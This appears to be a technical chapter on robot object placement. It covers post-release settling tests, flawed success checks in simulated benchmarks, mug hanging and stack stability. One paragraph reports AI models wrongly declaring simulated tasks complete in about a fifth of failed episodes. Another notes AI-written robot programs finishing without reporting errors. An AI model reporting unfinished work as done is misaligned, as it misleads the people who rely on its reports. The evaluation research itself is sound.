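Tilting the gripper slightly was enough to let the plastic plate slide off during the retreat. The paper plate stuck to the finger until the other hand scraped it off. Holladay and colleagues attribute the sticking to the plate's low weight and high friction. Under Coulomb's law of friction, weight wouldn't affect whether the plate slides, so friction is the likelier cause unless the finger pads were slightly sticky.

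The formula predicts tipping poorly. It gives a level tower 5 cm above the table a 2.5% chance of tipping, but the tower fell in nine of ten drops. The formula is still useful for comparing release poses, since lower and more level ones score better, and to use the guiding hand, the robot only needs to know which way the tower is likely to tip. The guiding hand must then move away too. If the tower is leaning on the robot's wrist, it will fall when the wrist moves, so the robot can't treat the tower as placed until both hands are clear.

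## Testing the placement after release

An object that is about to fall is usually motionless at the moment of release, so a useful check has to come later. A settling test checks, after a delay, that the object is at rest in the intended place on the intended support.

The test can pass an object that is still falling, or fail one that would have settled correctly a moment later.

### The steps

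1. Confirm that the gripper is open and clear of the object.
2. Wait while the robot keeps still.
3. Track the object's pose over a window and check both its speed and its total drift.
4. Confirm that the intended support carries the object.
5. Confirm the task's own condition, for example that the mug is upright.
6. If the object can take it, nudge it and repeat steps 2 to 5.

The wait should begin only when the gripper is clear of the object, and a command to open the gripper is poor evidence of that. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the success checks of RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. To count an object as placed on a stand, the check required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have an "open" command. Song and colleagues had the robot carry a computer mouse over the stand,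 then sent the "open" command. The check reported success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. Their corrected check counts an object as released only when the gripper exerts no force on it.

Checking that the fingers are open is not enough either, because an object can stick to them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined 4,800 episodes in RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, and flagged 179 in which the object touched only the fingers half a second after they opened and then moved at least 10 cm with them. A visual check of 20 flagged clips confirmed the fault in 10.

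Requiring a minimum distance between the fingers and the object catches cases where a fingertip is still propping the object up. On an open shelf, 2 cm is reasonable. A smaller limit might miss some of these cases, and a larger one might fail a good placement in a narrow rack, where the gripper has no room to open or withdraw that far.

### How long to wait

A thin rod shows why a short wait is dangerous. Suppose a rod 20 cm long stands on its lower end, 0.1° from vertical, and the lower end doesn't slip. For small angles, its tilt $\theta$ grows according to

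$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2L}\,\theta$$

where $L$ is the rod's length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the rod starts at rest, the solution is

$$\theta(t) = 0.1° \times \cosh(8.58\,t)$$

with $t$ in seconds.

| Time after release | Tilt | Turning speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.1° | 0°/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.4° | 4°/s |
| 0.35 s | 1.0° | 9°/s |
| 0.5 s | 3.6° | 31°/s |
| 0.62 s | 10° | 87°/s |

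A test that waits a quarter of a second and allows 1° of tilt passes this rod, even though less than 0.4 seconds later the rod has tilted by 10°. Tightening the limit to 0.3° would catch it, but few cameras can measure an angle that precisely. It is easier to wait longer, because the tilt grows roughly tenfold every 0.27 seconds. After a full second, the 1° limit would catch even a rod that started only 0.0004° from vertical.

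Taller objects need a longer test, in proportion to the square root of their height. A 1.8 m broom handle takes three times as long to fall as the 20 cm rod. Starting from the same 0.1°, its tilt is only 0.9° after one second, which would pass, but about 15° after two seconds.

Real objects rarely stand on a point, and a flat base would hold most of them at such a small tilt. But a box released slightly past its balance point over an edge accelerates away from that point in the same way.

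A strict limit on motion after a fixed wait creates the opposite error, failing objects that are still settling. A mug swinging on a hook may need several seconds to come to rest, and soft objects can be slow too. In drop tests from *RFW-S* (2026), a paper on simulated deformable objects, a memory-foam cushion and a rug failed a settling criterion because they were still moving when the test window ended. The recording of the cushion covers only about 0.4 seconds. *RFW-S* uses settling as a diagnostic and does not require it for final acceptance.

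*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) measured this error in a task where one robot arm passes a cube to the other. The usual check counted a success as soon as its conditions held. A stricter check also required the receiving hand to hold the cube steadily within the next two seconds. For one policy, 183 successes failed the stricter check, but 120 of these were slow but complete handovers, with the hand still holding the cube ten seconds later.

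The solution is to separate the stillness window from the deadline. The evaluator might require one second of stillness at any time within ten seconds of release. An object that settles immediately then passes after about a second, while a swinging mug has time to settle. Even if 1,000 trials all used the full ten seconds, the waiting would add less than three hours.

The result also depends on what the robot does during the wait. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a collection of simulated robot tests, describes a window in which the simulator keeps running while the robot's last command is held. RoboLab holds the command for two seconds. If that command keeps the gripper closed, the window tests only the grip. Letting the robot's policy continue avoids this, but the policy may knock over or pick up an object that would have stayed in place.

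### Speed and drift

A single speed reading can mislead because a swinging or rocking object stops briefly at the end of each swing. An object can also stay below a speed limit for a while after it starts to fall. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of how well robot policies follow instructions, requires a placed object to move at less than 8 cm/s and turn at less than 1 radian per second. The middle of the 20 cm rod takes about 0.54 seconds to reach 8 cm/s, and by then the rod has tilted by more than 5°. *ManipScope* also checks location, release and contact, but it records success as soon as all the conditions hold, without requiring them to persist.

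Limits on the change per step have a similar weakness, because small changes can add up. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated laboratory tasks, counts a petri dish as placed if its height changes by no more than 2 mm between control steps and it stays within the target limits for half a second. At the default 30 steps per second, a dish could sink by 3 cm in that half second and still pass. A limit on total drift over the same period would catch this.

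The drift limit can be very small in simulation, where the exact pose is available, but with a camera it has to exceed the measurement noise. Suppose each position reading has a random error of 1 mm and the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The speed calculated from two successive pictures then has an error of about 42 mm/s, nearly as large as a typical speed limit. If the software averages ten pictures at the start of the window and ten at the end, the error in the drift is about 0.45 mm, provided the errors are independent. A drift limit of 2 mm would then cause almost no false alarms.

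The software should measure drift from the start of the window, not from the release, because an object often drops a harmless millimetre or two onto its support. The object's final distance from its target is a separate measurement, with a tolerance that depends on the task.

### Support and the task's own condition

A simulator can list which objects touch and how hard they press on each other. *RobotWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate robots, checks in its white-mug task that the mug touches the table, is detached from the gripper and stands near the centre. *MolmoB0T* (2026) requires the receptacle to carry at least 50% of the object's weight. The receptacle must also not have moved more than 10 cm or turned more than 45°, which excludes cases where the robot pushed a bowl across the table.

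The 50% limit would accept the tilted mug from the earlier example, whose coaster carries 70% of its weight, so that task needs a limit close to 100%. Requiring exactly 100% would fail a mug that lightly touches a neighbour. Outside simulation, an evaluator could put the coaster on a small scale, but most evaluators have to judge the support from camera views of the underside and edges.

The task's own success condition catches errors that a general stability test misses, such as an upside-down mug or the wrong object in the right place. *OpenRUA* (2026) analysed failures of AI agents that control a robot and check their own work. In 7 failures on the LIBERO benchmark and 10 on RoboCasa, the agent's final check was coarser than the benchmark's. In one episode, the agent judged from a 3D point cloud that a drawer was shut when it was still slightly open. In another, the agent checked the placement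 but not which object it had placed.

Tolerances can be too loose or too tight. Song and colleagues found a check that counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. Another task's instruction was only to move a stapler onto a mat, but the check also required a particular rotation and rejected a stapler that was 5° off. The policy Evo-1 got no credit on this task under the original check but succeeded in most episodes once Song and colleagues removed the rotation requirement. A tolerance should follow from the instruction or from how someone will use the object. Angle, for example, matters for a plate in a rack but seldom for a stapler on a mat.

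### The optional nudge

A nudge tests the stability margin on the real object, much as the simulated disturbances do during planning. The force should be enough to tip a marginal placement but not a good one. The 500 g box in the shelf example tips at about 1 N with a 2 cm margin and at 0.5 N with a 1 cm margin, so a slow push of 0.7 N at the height of its centre of mass would tip it only with the smaller margin. With either margin, the box would stay upright at 0.2 N and tip at 1.5 N.

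The most informative push is also the most likely to knock the object off the shelf, so the evaluator should record the result of the first five steps before pushing. In simulation, the evaluator can save the scene and push the object in a copy. With a glass on a real shelf, it may be better to skip the push or tap the shelf instead.

### Success checks in use

In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) describe a form of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, that has no wait before the success check. They tested six frontier AI models on ten of its long tasks, for 1,800 episodes in total. The models moved a simulated arm by giving target poses and gripper commands. LIBERO checked the goal conditions after every control step, 20 times a second, and ended the episode as a success the first time they held, even if the arm had not finished its current motion.

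The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 44 of 100 episodes at its highest reasoning setting, and all the models together succeeded in 400 episodes. None of these successes had to last longer than one step. In one step, the 20 cm rod's tilt would grow only from 0.1° to 0.11°, so the results don't show how many objects would have stayed in place.

Other benchmarks include some of the missing conditions. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a set of simulated home-rearrangement tasks, requires that the robot is no longer grasping the object, the object is within 15 cm of its goal, and an "is static" flag is true. A test that reuses this rule needs the flag to cover the object as well as the robot, because a bottle can keep rolling after the arm stops.

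Liu and colleagues use hold times for most of their laboratory tasks. When a robot puts a centrifuge tube on an electronic balance, the tube must stay within a circle over the pan and within a 10 cm height range for one second. The task description requires the robot to release the tube, but the numerical rule has no condition on the gripper, so a robot could also pass by holding the tube steadily in the right place. The rule also has no tilt limit, although the benchmark sets a 10° limit for taking the tube off the balance.

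In the table, a dash means that the stated rule has no such condition.

| Success check | Release | Position or support | Stillness | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, object on stand | "open" command | within 3 cm horizontally | – | one step |
| *ManipScope*, placement | gripper released | location and contact | below 8 cm/s and 1 rad/s | one step |
| *ManiSkill-HAB*, placement | not grasped | within 15 cm | "is static" flag | – |
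| *MolmoB0T*, into a receptacle | – | at least 50% of weight | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, petri dish | – | position and height limits | 2 mm of height per step | 0.5 s |
| Liu and colleagues, tube on balance | – | over the pan, 10 cm height range | – | 1 s |

Requiring an object to stay near its goal for a set time does not test whether it stays there after release. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) counts an object as placed if it stays within 10 cm of its goal for ten steps, or about one second, so a hand can meet the criterion without ever letting go.

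Mistakes in a check can also affect training, not just the reported score. Liu and colleagues replay human demonstrations with small changes and keep as training data only the replays that pass the check. If the check wrongly passes a replay, the robot learns from a failed placement.

Some success criteria deliberately exclude what happens after release. In one cube-picking task for robot hands, dropping the cube into a cup counts as a success even if the cup then falls over. This makes sense for an experiment about picking things up, but the success rate is a poor measure of stable placement.

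Human judges can apply a less rigid rule. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), a placement succeeds if the object is on top of the other object or surface "in a stable configuration" and the robot isn't grasping it. But a person also decides when the trial has succeeded and stops it then. Without a stated waiting time, two judges could disagree about an object that falls a second later.

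### What changes when the checks improve

Song and colleagues come closest to measuring the errors caused by judging success too soon. They used a language model to compare the instructions for 142 simulated tasks with their success checks, then staged the cases where the two might disagree. They confirmed 61 defects. In 40, the check accepted an incomplete task, and in 21 it rejected a completed one.

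The team then repaired the checks so that they measure physical contact instead of commands, use only the conditions in the instruction, and require those conditions to hold for one second. To make sure the new checks weren't too strict, the team ran them on scripted expert demonstrations, and 1,233 episodes passed. Finally, the team scored the same runs of published robot policies with the old and new checks.

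| Benchmark | Policies | Change in success rate, percentage points | Episodes with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 5 | −2.7 to −3.9 | 3.1% to 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 6 | 0 to −3.8 | 0% to 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 6 | +0.9 to +9.1 | 0.9% to 9.1% |

The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Scores on RoboDojo rose because most of its defects were extra requirements that were not in the instruction.

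These changes result from all the repairs together, so they don't show how much the one-second wait contributed. Only 3 of the 61 defects were successes that would not have lasted, such as a stack of three blocks that the original check accepted while it was toppling. At least ten were successes reported while the gripper still held the object. For these benchmarks, a proper release check would therefore fix more defects than a wait. The count may understate the timing problem, though, because the language model searched for mismatches between instructions and code, and an object about to fall can meet every condition in both.

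Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, treat settling as a safety rule separate from task success:

$$\Box(\text{released} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{settled})$$

The box means "at every moment", and the diamond means "then or at some later moment in the run". Every release must therefore lead to a settled object, including releases partway through a long task, which a check of only the final state would miss. The formula sets no deadline, so the software adds short grace periods and timeouts where it needs them.

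They applied this rule and others to seven robot policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs per task. On RoboCasa365, the risk of a violation per release was comparable to the risk per opportunity of an unsafe collision or contact. Successful runs still broke some of the safety rules, although failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity. The method relies on exact poses and contacts from the simulator, so errors in estimating these on a real robot would make some of its results wrong.

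### Vision-language models as judges

A robot in a real kitchen has no list of contacts to check, so researchers have tried using vision-language models to judge the result from images. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 test called FailBench, in which the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging robot task success, where guessing would give 0.5. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 77% of good placements and 77% of bad ones, and the robot places 90 of 100 objects correctly. The detector would classify about 72 placements as successes and reject about 28, of which about 21 were good.

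In Espinola and colleagues' experiments, the models could see the camera images but not the success check, and could end an episode by declaring the task done. They wrongly declared success 287 times, in about a fifth of the 1,400 failed episodes. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had put tomato sauce and ketchup in the basket, but the alphabet soup the task required was still on the table. LIBERO ends an episode at the first success, so the models never had to judge a completed task. The count therefore shows how often they wrongly declared a task done, but not how accurately they judge completion overall.

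Better images can help. Song and colleagues had a vision-language model review 183 suspected defects using views from several cameras aimed at the objects, including frames taken after a short wait. The model rejected about two-thirds of them. Two people confirmed every remaining defect and found no real defects in a sample of 50 that the model had rejected. This is a favourable setting, because only disagreements that were clear from the pictures counted as defects.

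A model's instructions can guard against some common mistakes. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which uses a model to criticise robot actions, warns the model in its prompt that a command is not visual proof and that selected frames are not continuous video.

A vision-language model can't detect movement that its images don't resolve. Espinola and colleagues' cameras produce images 256 pixels wide, so if an image covers 1 m of the scene, each pixel spans about 4 mm. A quarter of a second after release, the top of the 20 cm rod has leaned only 1.5 mm from the vertical, less than half a pixel. After 0.62 seconds it has leaned 3.5 cm, or about nine pixels, which a model could detect if it received both frames and the time between them. A vision-language model is therefore better suited to checking that the right object is on the right support, and pose tracking over the full window is better suited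 to checking that the object is at rest.

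## Hanging a mug on a rack

A mug on a rack hangs from one small contact, where the top of the handle's opening rests on the peg that passes through it. The mug's centre of mass settles below this contact. An error of a few millimetres can make the robot drop the mug before the peg is inside the handle, but after that the mug can fall almost a centimetre, turn and swing, and still hang safely.

### What holds the mug up

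The mug is a pendulum when viewed along the peg. A steady 0.5 N sideways push at the centre of mass of a 350 g mug tilts the line from the peg to the centre of mass by about 8 degrees.

The mug also turns as it settles. If a robot releases it upright with the peg through the handle, the centre of mass is several centimetres to one side of the peg, so the mug rotates until the centre of mass is below the peg. Without friction, the peg normally ends up in the part of the opening farthest from the centre of mass, where the mug hangs lowest. Friction can stop the mug earlier if the handle's surface at the contact is close enough to horizontal, which is within 17 degrees for a friction coefficient of 0.3. The mug's final angle therefore depends on the handle's shape and on friction.

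The mug can slide along the peg. Gravity pulls the handle towards the post if the tip points upwards, but only friction keeps the mug on if the tip points downwards. The table gives the force along the peg pulling the handle of a 350 g mug towards the tip.

| Peg | Friction coefficient 0.3 | Friction coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tip 15° up | 1.9 N | 1.2 N |
| Level | 1.0 N | 0.3 N |
| Tip 15° down | 0.1 N | slides off by itself |

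A peg that slopes upward makes the mug harder to pull off and makes friction less important. This helps a robot because it can see the peg's slope but not how slippery a wet handle is.

### From the target to the settled state

kPAM defines the hanging goal with three keypoints. A constraint puts the centre of the handle at a target point on the peg's axis, while two penalty terms draw the top centre and bottom centre of the mug towards their usual positions. Because only the handle's position is strictly required, the solver can adapt to mugs of different sizes.

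A robot can't hang mugs of different sizes by moving each one to the same fixed pose. Suppose the centre of a large mug's handle is 55 mm from the mug's axis. On a mug of the same design at 70% of the size, the distance is 38.5 mm. If the robot puts the small mug's axis where the large mug's axis was, the centre of the handle ends up 16.5 mm from the peg, and the peg misses the opening.

Manuelli and colleagues show the handle-centre keypoint in pictures but do not define it in words. It has to lie in the opening, since a point on the handle itself would drive the peg into the ceramic. Assume that it is exactly in the middle. If the opening has height $h$ in the release pose and the peg has radius $r$, the gap between the top of the peg and the handle above it is

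$$\delta = \frac{h}{2} - r$$

For an opening 25 mm high and a peg of 4 mm radius, this gives 12.5 − 4 = 8.5 mm. When the gripper opens, the mug falls 8.5 mm before the handle lands on the peg. The fall takes about 0.04 seconds and ends at 0.4 m/s, and the mug then turns and swings. The settled state therefore differs from the target state, even if the robot met the target perfectly. A success check that required the handle's centre to be within 5 mm of its target would fail this mug, although it is hanging correctly.

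The centre of the opening is still a good target for the approach. That 8.5 mm is also the clearance above and below the peg, so centring the handle leaves the most room for error in both directions. Aiming for the settled pose from the start would leave 17 mm on one side of the peg and none on the other. A better plan is to bring the handle over the peg with the opening centred, lower the mug until the peg carries its weight, and then open the fingers.

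A tilted handle leaves less room for the peg. If the handle is 10 mm wide, measured along the peg, and is tilted 30 degrees from perpendicular to it, the clearance on each side falls from 8.5 mm to about 4.3 mm. This is one reason the goal must include the top and bottom keypoints as well as the handle's centre.

These keypoints don't show whether the peg is inside the handle. The handle's centre could be on the peg's axis but just beyond the tip, and the mug would fall. A direct test needs a few more points, around the inner edge of the handle and at the two ends of the peg. The handle points outline a surface across the opening, and the peg is inside if the line between its ends crosses that surface. If the peg is inside and the mug is at rest with nothing else touching it, the peg must be carrying all of the mug's weight.

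### The rack trials of 2019

The kPAM team tested hanging on 30 mugs the system had never handled, with the rack in a fixed, known position. The arm moved each mug to a point 10 cm out from its target, in the direction of the peg, and then in a straight line to the target. The team counted a trial as a success if the mug ended up hanging on the rack by its handle, regardless of its distance from the target.

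Every trial with a regular mug succeeded. Five mugs were small (handle less than 2 cm high or less than 2 cm wide), and 50% of trials with them succeeded. The detector's training data contained no mugs that small.

The number of trials is uncertain. The main text gives five per mug, or 150 in total, but a caption to the photographs of the results gives 120, which would be four per mug. Four per mug would also fit the 50% success rate for the five small mugs, with 10 successes in 20 trials, whereas five per mug would make 25 trials, which can't be split in half. If there were four per mug, the regular mugs had 100 trials without a failure, which suggests a true failure rate below about 3% for similar mugs on the same rack.

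The trials failed because the mug's handle missed the peg. A shift of less than 1 cm as the gripper closed could cause a failure, and a detection error of 0.5 to 1 cm could make the handle miss the rack. These figures fit the clearance formula. With a peg of 4 mm radius, a 20 mm opening leaves 6 mm on each side, so the handle would clear the peg with an error of 5 mm but not 10 mm. A 15 mm opening leaves 3.5 mm on each side, so even a 5 mm error would make it miss.

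The camera was on the robot's wrist and could not see the mug properly once the gripper held it. Manuelli and colleagues suggest adding an external camera so the robot can locate the keypoints again after grasping and correct for the shift. This would help more than a better model of what happens after release, because regular mugs nearly always stayed on the rack once the handle was on the peg.

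### Learning from simulated drops

It isn't obvious where a mug's handle should go on a curved or branched hook. Driess, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Models as Functionals of Signed-Distance Fields for Manipulation Planning*, use a simulator to determine which poses work. They describe the mug and the hook by signed-distance fields. A signed-distance field gives the distance from any point to the object's surface, with a negative sign if the point is inside the object. Unlike a set of keypoints, it describes the whole shape, including the hole in the handle.

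The training data came from placing mugs in random poses around hooks of various shapes and dropping them in the Bullet simulator. A pose counted as a success if the mug did not overlap the hook and did not fall to the ground. Successes were so rare that most of the 1,600 training scenes had one successful pose and 19 failures. A neural network then learned a function of the two fields that is zero for poses predicted to succeed and positive for the rest.

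A planner searches for a pose where this function is zero. It also keeps the volume shared by the two objects at zero:

$$H_{\text{coll}} = \int [\phi_{\text{mug}}(x) < 0]\,[\phi_{\text{hook}}(x) < 0]\,dx$$

Each bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral counts only the space inside both objects. The search can get stuck, so the planner restarts it from up to 20 random poses.

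Driess and colleagues tested the method on 150 new scenes. The planner found a solution in 148 of them (98.7%). When the simulator dropped the mugs, 131 of these solutions (88.5%) were stable and free of collisions, so the method solved 87.3% of all scenes. In the other 17 solutions, the network had accepted a pose that failed.

| Method | Solution found | Solutions that worked | Scenes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
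| Signed-distance fields, up to 20 restarts | 98.7% | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| The same, single search | 51.3% | 93.5% | 47.3% |
| Signed-distance fields, random sampling only | 83.8% | 82.3% | 68.9% |

The best version solved 52% of the scenes when it used point clouds instead of signed-distance fields, and 34% when it used grids that record only whether each cell is full or empty.

This method's training labels depend on where the mug ends up, which the handle-centre target does not take into account. But "does not fall to the ground" is a broad definition of success, and Driess and colleagues found that some solutions used parts of the hook other than the obvious one. That is fine if the owner just wants the mug off the table. If the mug has to hang by its handle on a particular peg, the planner also needs the test for whether the peg is inside the handle.

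The labels also depend on the simulator's friction and contact model. The Placeit! trials, where the disturbance filter was decisive for hanging the mug, are more direct evidence that simulated drops can help on a real arm.

### When the rack moves

The kPAM trials relied on a rack in a known place. *TAX-Pose* (Pan, Okorn and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the goal as the mug's pose relative to the rack, called a cross-pose. Its network takes 3D points from both objects and predicts the movement that brings the mug to the right place on the rack. In some tasks, it learned from as few as ten real demonstrations.

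Predicting the relation directly avoids adding up two errors, one in the mug's pose and one in the rack's. To define success, let $T_A^*$ and $T_B^*$ be the poses of the mug and the rack in a completed example. The task is complete in new poses $T_A$ and $T_B$ if a single rigid transform $T$ gives

$$T_A = T\,T_A^*, \qquad T_B = T\,T_B^*$$

So if the rack moves 20 cm to the left, the mug's goal moves with it, and the same holds when the rack turns about the vertical. But the definition allows any $T$, including one that tilts the rack, and tilting the rack does not change the direction of gravity. A peg that slopes 15 degrees upwards will slope 15 degrees downwards if the rack leans 30 degrees towards the peg's tip, and the mug will then slide off unless the friction coefficient is at least 0.27. The mug's pose relative to the rack has not changed, so the task is still complete under the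 formula.

A robot that uses this kind of goal to hang a mug should therefore check the peg's direction relative to gravity before it releases the mug. It also needs demonstrations that end with the mug hanging freely, because a demonstration recorded while someone is still holding the mug can teach a pose that the mug would not keep once released.

Pan and colleagues also assume that each rack pose has only one correct mug pose. This assumption suits a task with one designated peg, but a mug can hang at many points along a peg, and most racks have several pegs.

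### Getting the handle over the hook

A correct hanging pose is of little use if the robot can't reach it. The mug can approach a straight peg along the peg's axis, as in the kPAM trials. If the hook curls upwards, the handle has to pass over the tip and then follow the curve down. A straight approach may push the outside of the handle against the hook.

OmniHang (2021) predicts which points on the object and the hook should touch, computes a hanging pose from them, and then searches for a collision-free path. *SKT-Hang* (Kuo, Chao and Chen, 2023) predicts the path itself. It describes the task as a series of positions for one keypoint, fixed to the object where it touches the hook when hanging.

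The choice of keypoint affects how far the object falls after release. A simulator finds the contact points by hanging the objects, so the keypoint is on the surface that bears the load, not in the middle of the opening. If the prediction is accurate, the object is already touching the hook at the end of the path and has almost no distance to fall.

To predict a path, the network first sorts the hook into one of five types and retrieves a typical path for that type. It then estimates where on the hook the object should hang, moves the end of the path there, and bends the rest to fit the shape of the hook. In simulation, the success rate was 58.2% without the bending step and 83.7% with it.

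The simulated test paired each of 50 objects with each of 60 new hooks, for 3,000 trials. Kuo and colleagues compared their method with their own versions of OmniHang and kPAM 2.0, a successor to kPAM. They gave those two versions the correct hanging pose for each object.

| Success rate by difficulty of the hook | kPAM 2.0 | OmniHang | SKT-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.0% | 62.9% | 85.5% |
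| Normal | 54.1% | 47.7% | 91.7% |
| Hard | 21.6% | 34.3% | 79.7% |
| Very hard | 8.8% | 15.3% | 77.7% |
| All | 40.1% | 40.1% | 83.7% |

The first two methods failed in about 60% of trials despite having the right final pose. These results show how much depends on the path. The version of kPAM 2.0 moved the object to its target without planning a way around the hook, which explains why it did worst on the most complicated shapes. OmniHang did plan a way around, but the camera saw only part of each hook, so the method had trouble predicting collisions. It also took 14 seconds per plan on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for SKT-Hang.

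The comparison is limited because researchers may get worse results from a competing method than its inventors would, and because SKT-Hang received the exact position and orientation of the keypoint on each object. A real robot would have to detect that keypoint and could make the same errors as kPAM. On a real arm, with ten objects and ten hooks, SKT-Hang succeeded in 92 of 100 trials.

### Hanging tasks for AI-written programs

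Hanging is still hard for AI models that write robot programs. Wang and colleagues also tested UniCraft, with GPT-6 Astra as the model, on simulated tasks that were not used to build its skill library. In one of these, ToolHang, the robot must assemble a frame and hang a tool from it by a ring.

In one recorded attempt, the program assembled the frame, brought the ring to the support, opened the gripper and withdrew. The tool stayed almost horizontal against the frame instead of hanging, so the attempt failed the benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that bringing the ring near the support is only an approach step, and that the ring must engage the support and carry the tool after release.

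A tool that hangs freely from a ring at one end should be close to vertical, because its centre of mass has to be below the ring. If it stays horizontal, the frame must be holding it at a second place, or the ring has jammed. A program could check the angle from a single camera image taken after a short wait. Before opening the gripper, it could also check whether the support passes through the ring, while it can still correct the position.

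On a simulated mug-hanging task from the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of five attempts, all with the same starting layout. It succeeded in all five attempts at both stacking bowls and stacking blocks. With only five attempts at hanging the mug, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%. The result also can't be compared directly with kPAM's, because people chose kPAM's keypoints, wrote its goal and trained its detector on mugs.

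Many attempts at hanging fail long before release. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorted the failures of AI-written robot programs by cause. A misplaced object was the most common cause in every task except Tool Hanging, and in 93% of these cases the program finished without reporting an error. In Tool Hanging, 45% of the failures were rejections by the motion planner. In three-fifths of those, the planner rejected every proposed grasp, so the robot never picked up the tool.

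The study's records also include the kind of geometric check that ToolHang needed. It tests whether a wrench's ring encloses the shank of a hook, and it returned false in the recorded case. Such a check can distinguish a tool on its hook from one merely touching it, which the distance between two keypoints can't do reliably.

### From symptom to cause

The table starts from what an observer sees and gives the most likely cause, with a way to confirm it.

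| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner refuses to start | no reachable grasp or path | read the planner's error before changing the target |
| The peg hits the handle or the side of the mug | detection error, or the mug moved during the grasp | locate the handle again while the gripper holds the mug |
| The handle catches on the tip of a curved hook | the final pose is right but the path is wrong | replay the path with the full shapes of both objects |
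| The mug falls as soon as the fingers open | the peg never entered the handle | test whether the peg crosses the opening before release |
| The mug drops a few millimetres and then hangs | normal settling from a centred target | compare the drop with $h/2 - r$ |
| The mug turns a long way after release | its centre of mass was not below the peg | compare the release angle with the settled angle |
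| The mug slides off over the tip | the peg is level or slopes down, and friction is too low | measure the peg's slope against gravity |
| The mug comes away with the gripper | a finger is still inside the handle | watch the mug during the first few centimetres of the retreat |
| The mug is still, but the peg is outside the handle | the mug is leaning on the rack or has caught on another part | test whether the peg crosses the opening after release |
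| The tool stays far from vertical | something else carries part of the weight, or the ring has jammed | look for a second contact, then nudge the tool |
| The mug fails the check but is hanging a few seconds later | it was still swinging | allow more time before the deadline |

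## Stacking one object on another

In a stack, each object stands on a support that can itself tip, roll or slide. Every added object also changes the load on everything below it, so a stack can fail between two objects that the robot stacked several steps earlier.

### How a stack fails

In the simplest failure, the upper object topples over the edge of the object below because its centre of mass lies outside the contact area.

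An added object can also upset a lower joint. Take two uniform blocks of equal weight, each 10 cm long. The lower block sticks out 4 cm past the edge of a shelf, and the upper block sticks out 4 cm past the end of the lower one, in the same direction. Checked one at a time, both blocks seem safe, since each has its centre of mass 1 cm inside the edge that supports it. But the upper block's centre of mass is 3 cm beyond the edge of the shelf. The shared centre of mass of the two blocks is therefore

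$$\frac{-1 + 3}{2} = 1\ \text{cm}$$

past the edge, and both blocks fall. With the same overhang at the top, the lower block can stick out by at most 3 cm.

Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, give the general rule for a single column of objects that have no dents or holes and touch on level surfaces. Number the objects from 1 at the bottom to $n$ at the top, and let $m_j$ be the mass and $c_j$ the centre of mass of object $j$. For every object $k$, the combined centre of mass of that object and everything above it,

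$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=k}^{n} m_j c_j}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} m_j}$$

has to lie directly above the contact area under object $k$. For such a column, this gives the same answer as the full force balance.

The joint between the lowest object and the table needs the same check. A load that balances on the top face of a straight-sided block can't tip the block, because the load presses down inside the base, but it can tip a slanted block, whose top face extends past its base. Suppose the base is 5 cm wide and the top face is shifted 3 cm to the right, which puts the block's centre of mass 1.5 cm to the right of the middle of the base. An equally heavy block centred on the top face brings the shared centre of mass to 2.25 cm, just inside the edge of the base at 2.5 cm. Moving the upper block 1 cm to the right brings the shared centre of mass to 2.75 cm, and the pair tips over, even though the upper block's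 centre of mass is still 1.5 cm inside the edge of the top face.

A ball touches a flat surface at one point, and a cylinder on its side touches it along a line, so either can roll away at the slightest tilt. A prism with ten flat sides is only slightly more stable. If its opposite sides are 5 cm apart, its centre of mass has to rise by only 1.3 mm for it to roll onto the next side, compared with about 10 mm for a 5 cm cube. A finger that drags slightly on the prism during release can easily supply the energy for a 1.3 mm rise.

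### A benchmark without easy cubes

Most early research on robot stacking used cubes, which avoid many of these problems. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) introduced RGB-Stacking, a DeepMind benchmark whose 152 objects are 3D-printed. A robot arm has 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one in a small basket, with a green object in the way. The gripper always points straight down. The learned agents receive camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings, but not the objects' positions.

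Every object starts as a cube that the designers deformed in one or two of four ways:

| Family | Deformation | Effect on stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | the square outline gains more sides | smaller top face, and the object rolls more easily |
| Trapezoid | two opposite sides slope towards each other | smaller top face, and no usable one in some orientations |
| Parallelogram | the whole object slants | top face is off-centre, so a load can tip the object |
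| Rectangle | the object stretches along one direction | more support in one direction, less in another |

Friction adds another difficulty. These objects easily slide off each other if the robot doesn't turn them the right way, according to *RoboCat* (2023), which used them to train a general-purpose robot agent.

Lee and colleagues tested their agents on five fixed sets of three objects, called triplets. The table gives success rates on real robots, with at least 200 attempts per triplet for each learned agent.

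| Triplet | Main difficulty | Scripted agent | Trained in simulation | Improved with real attempts | Triplets new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
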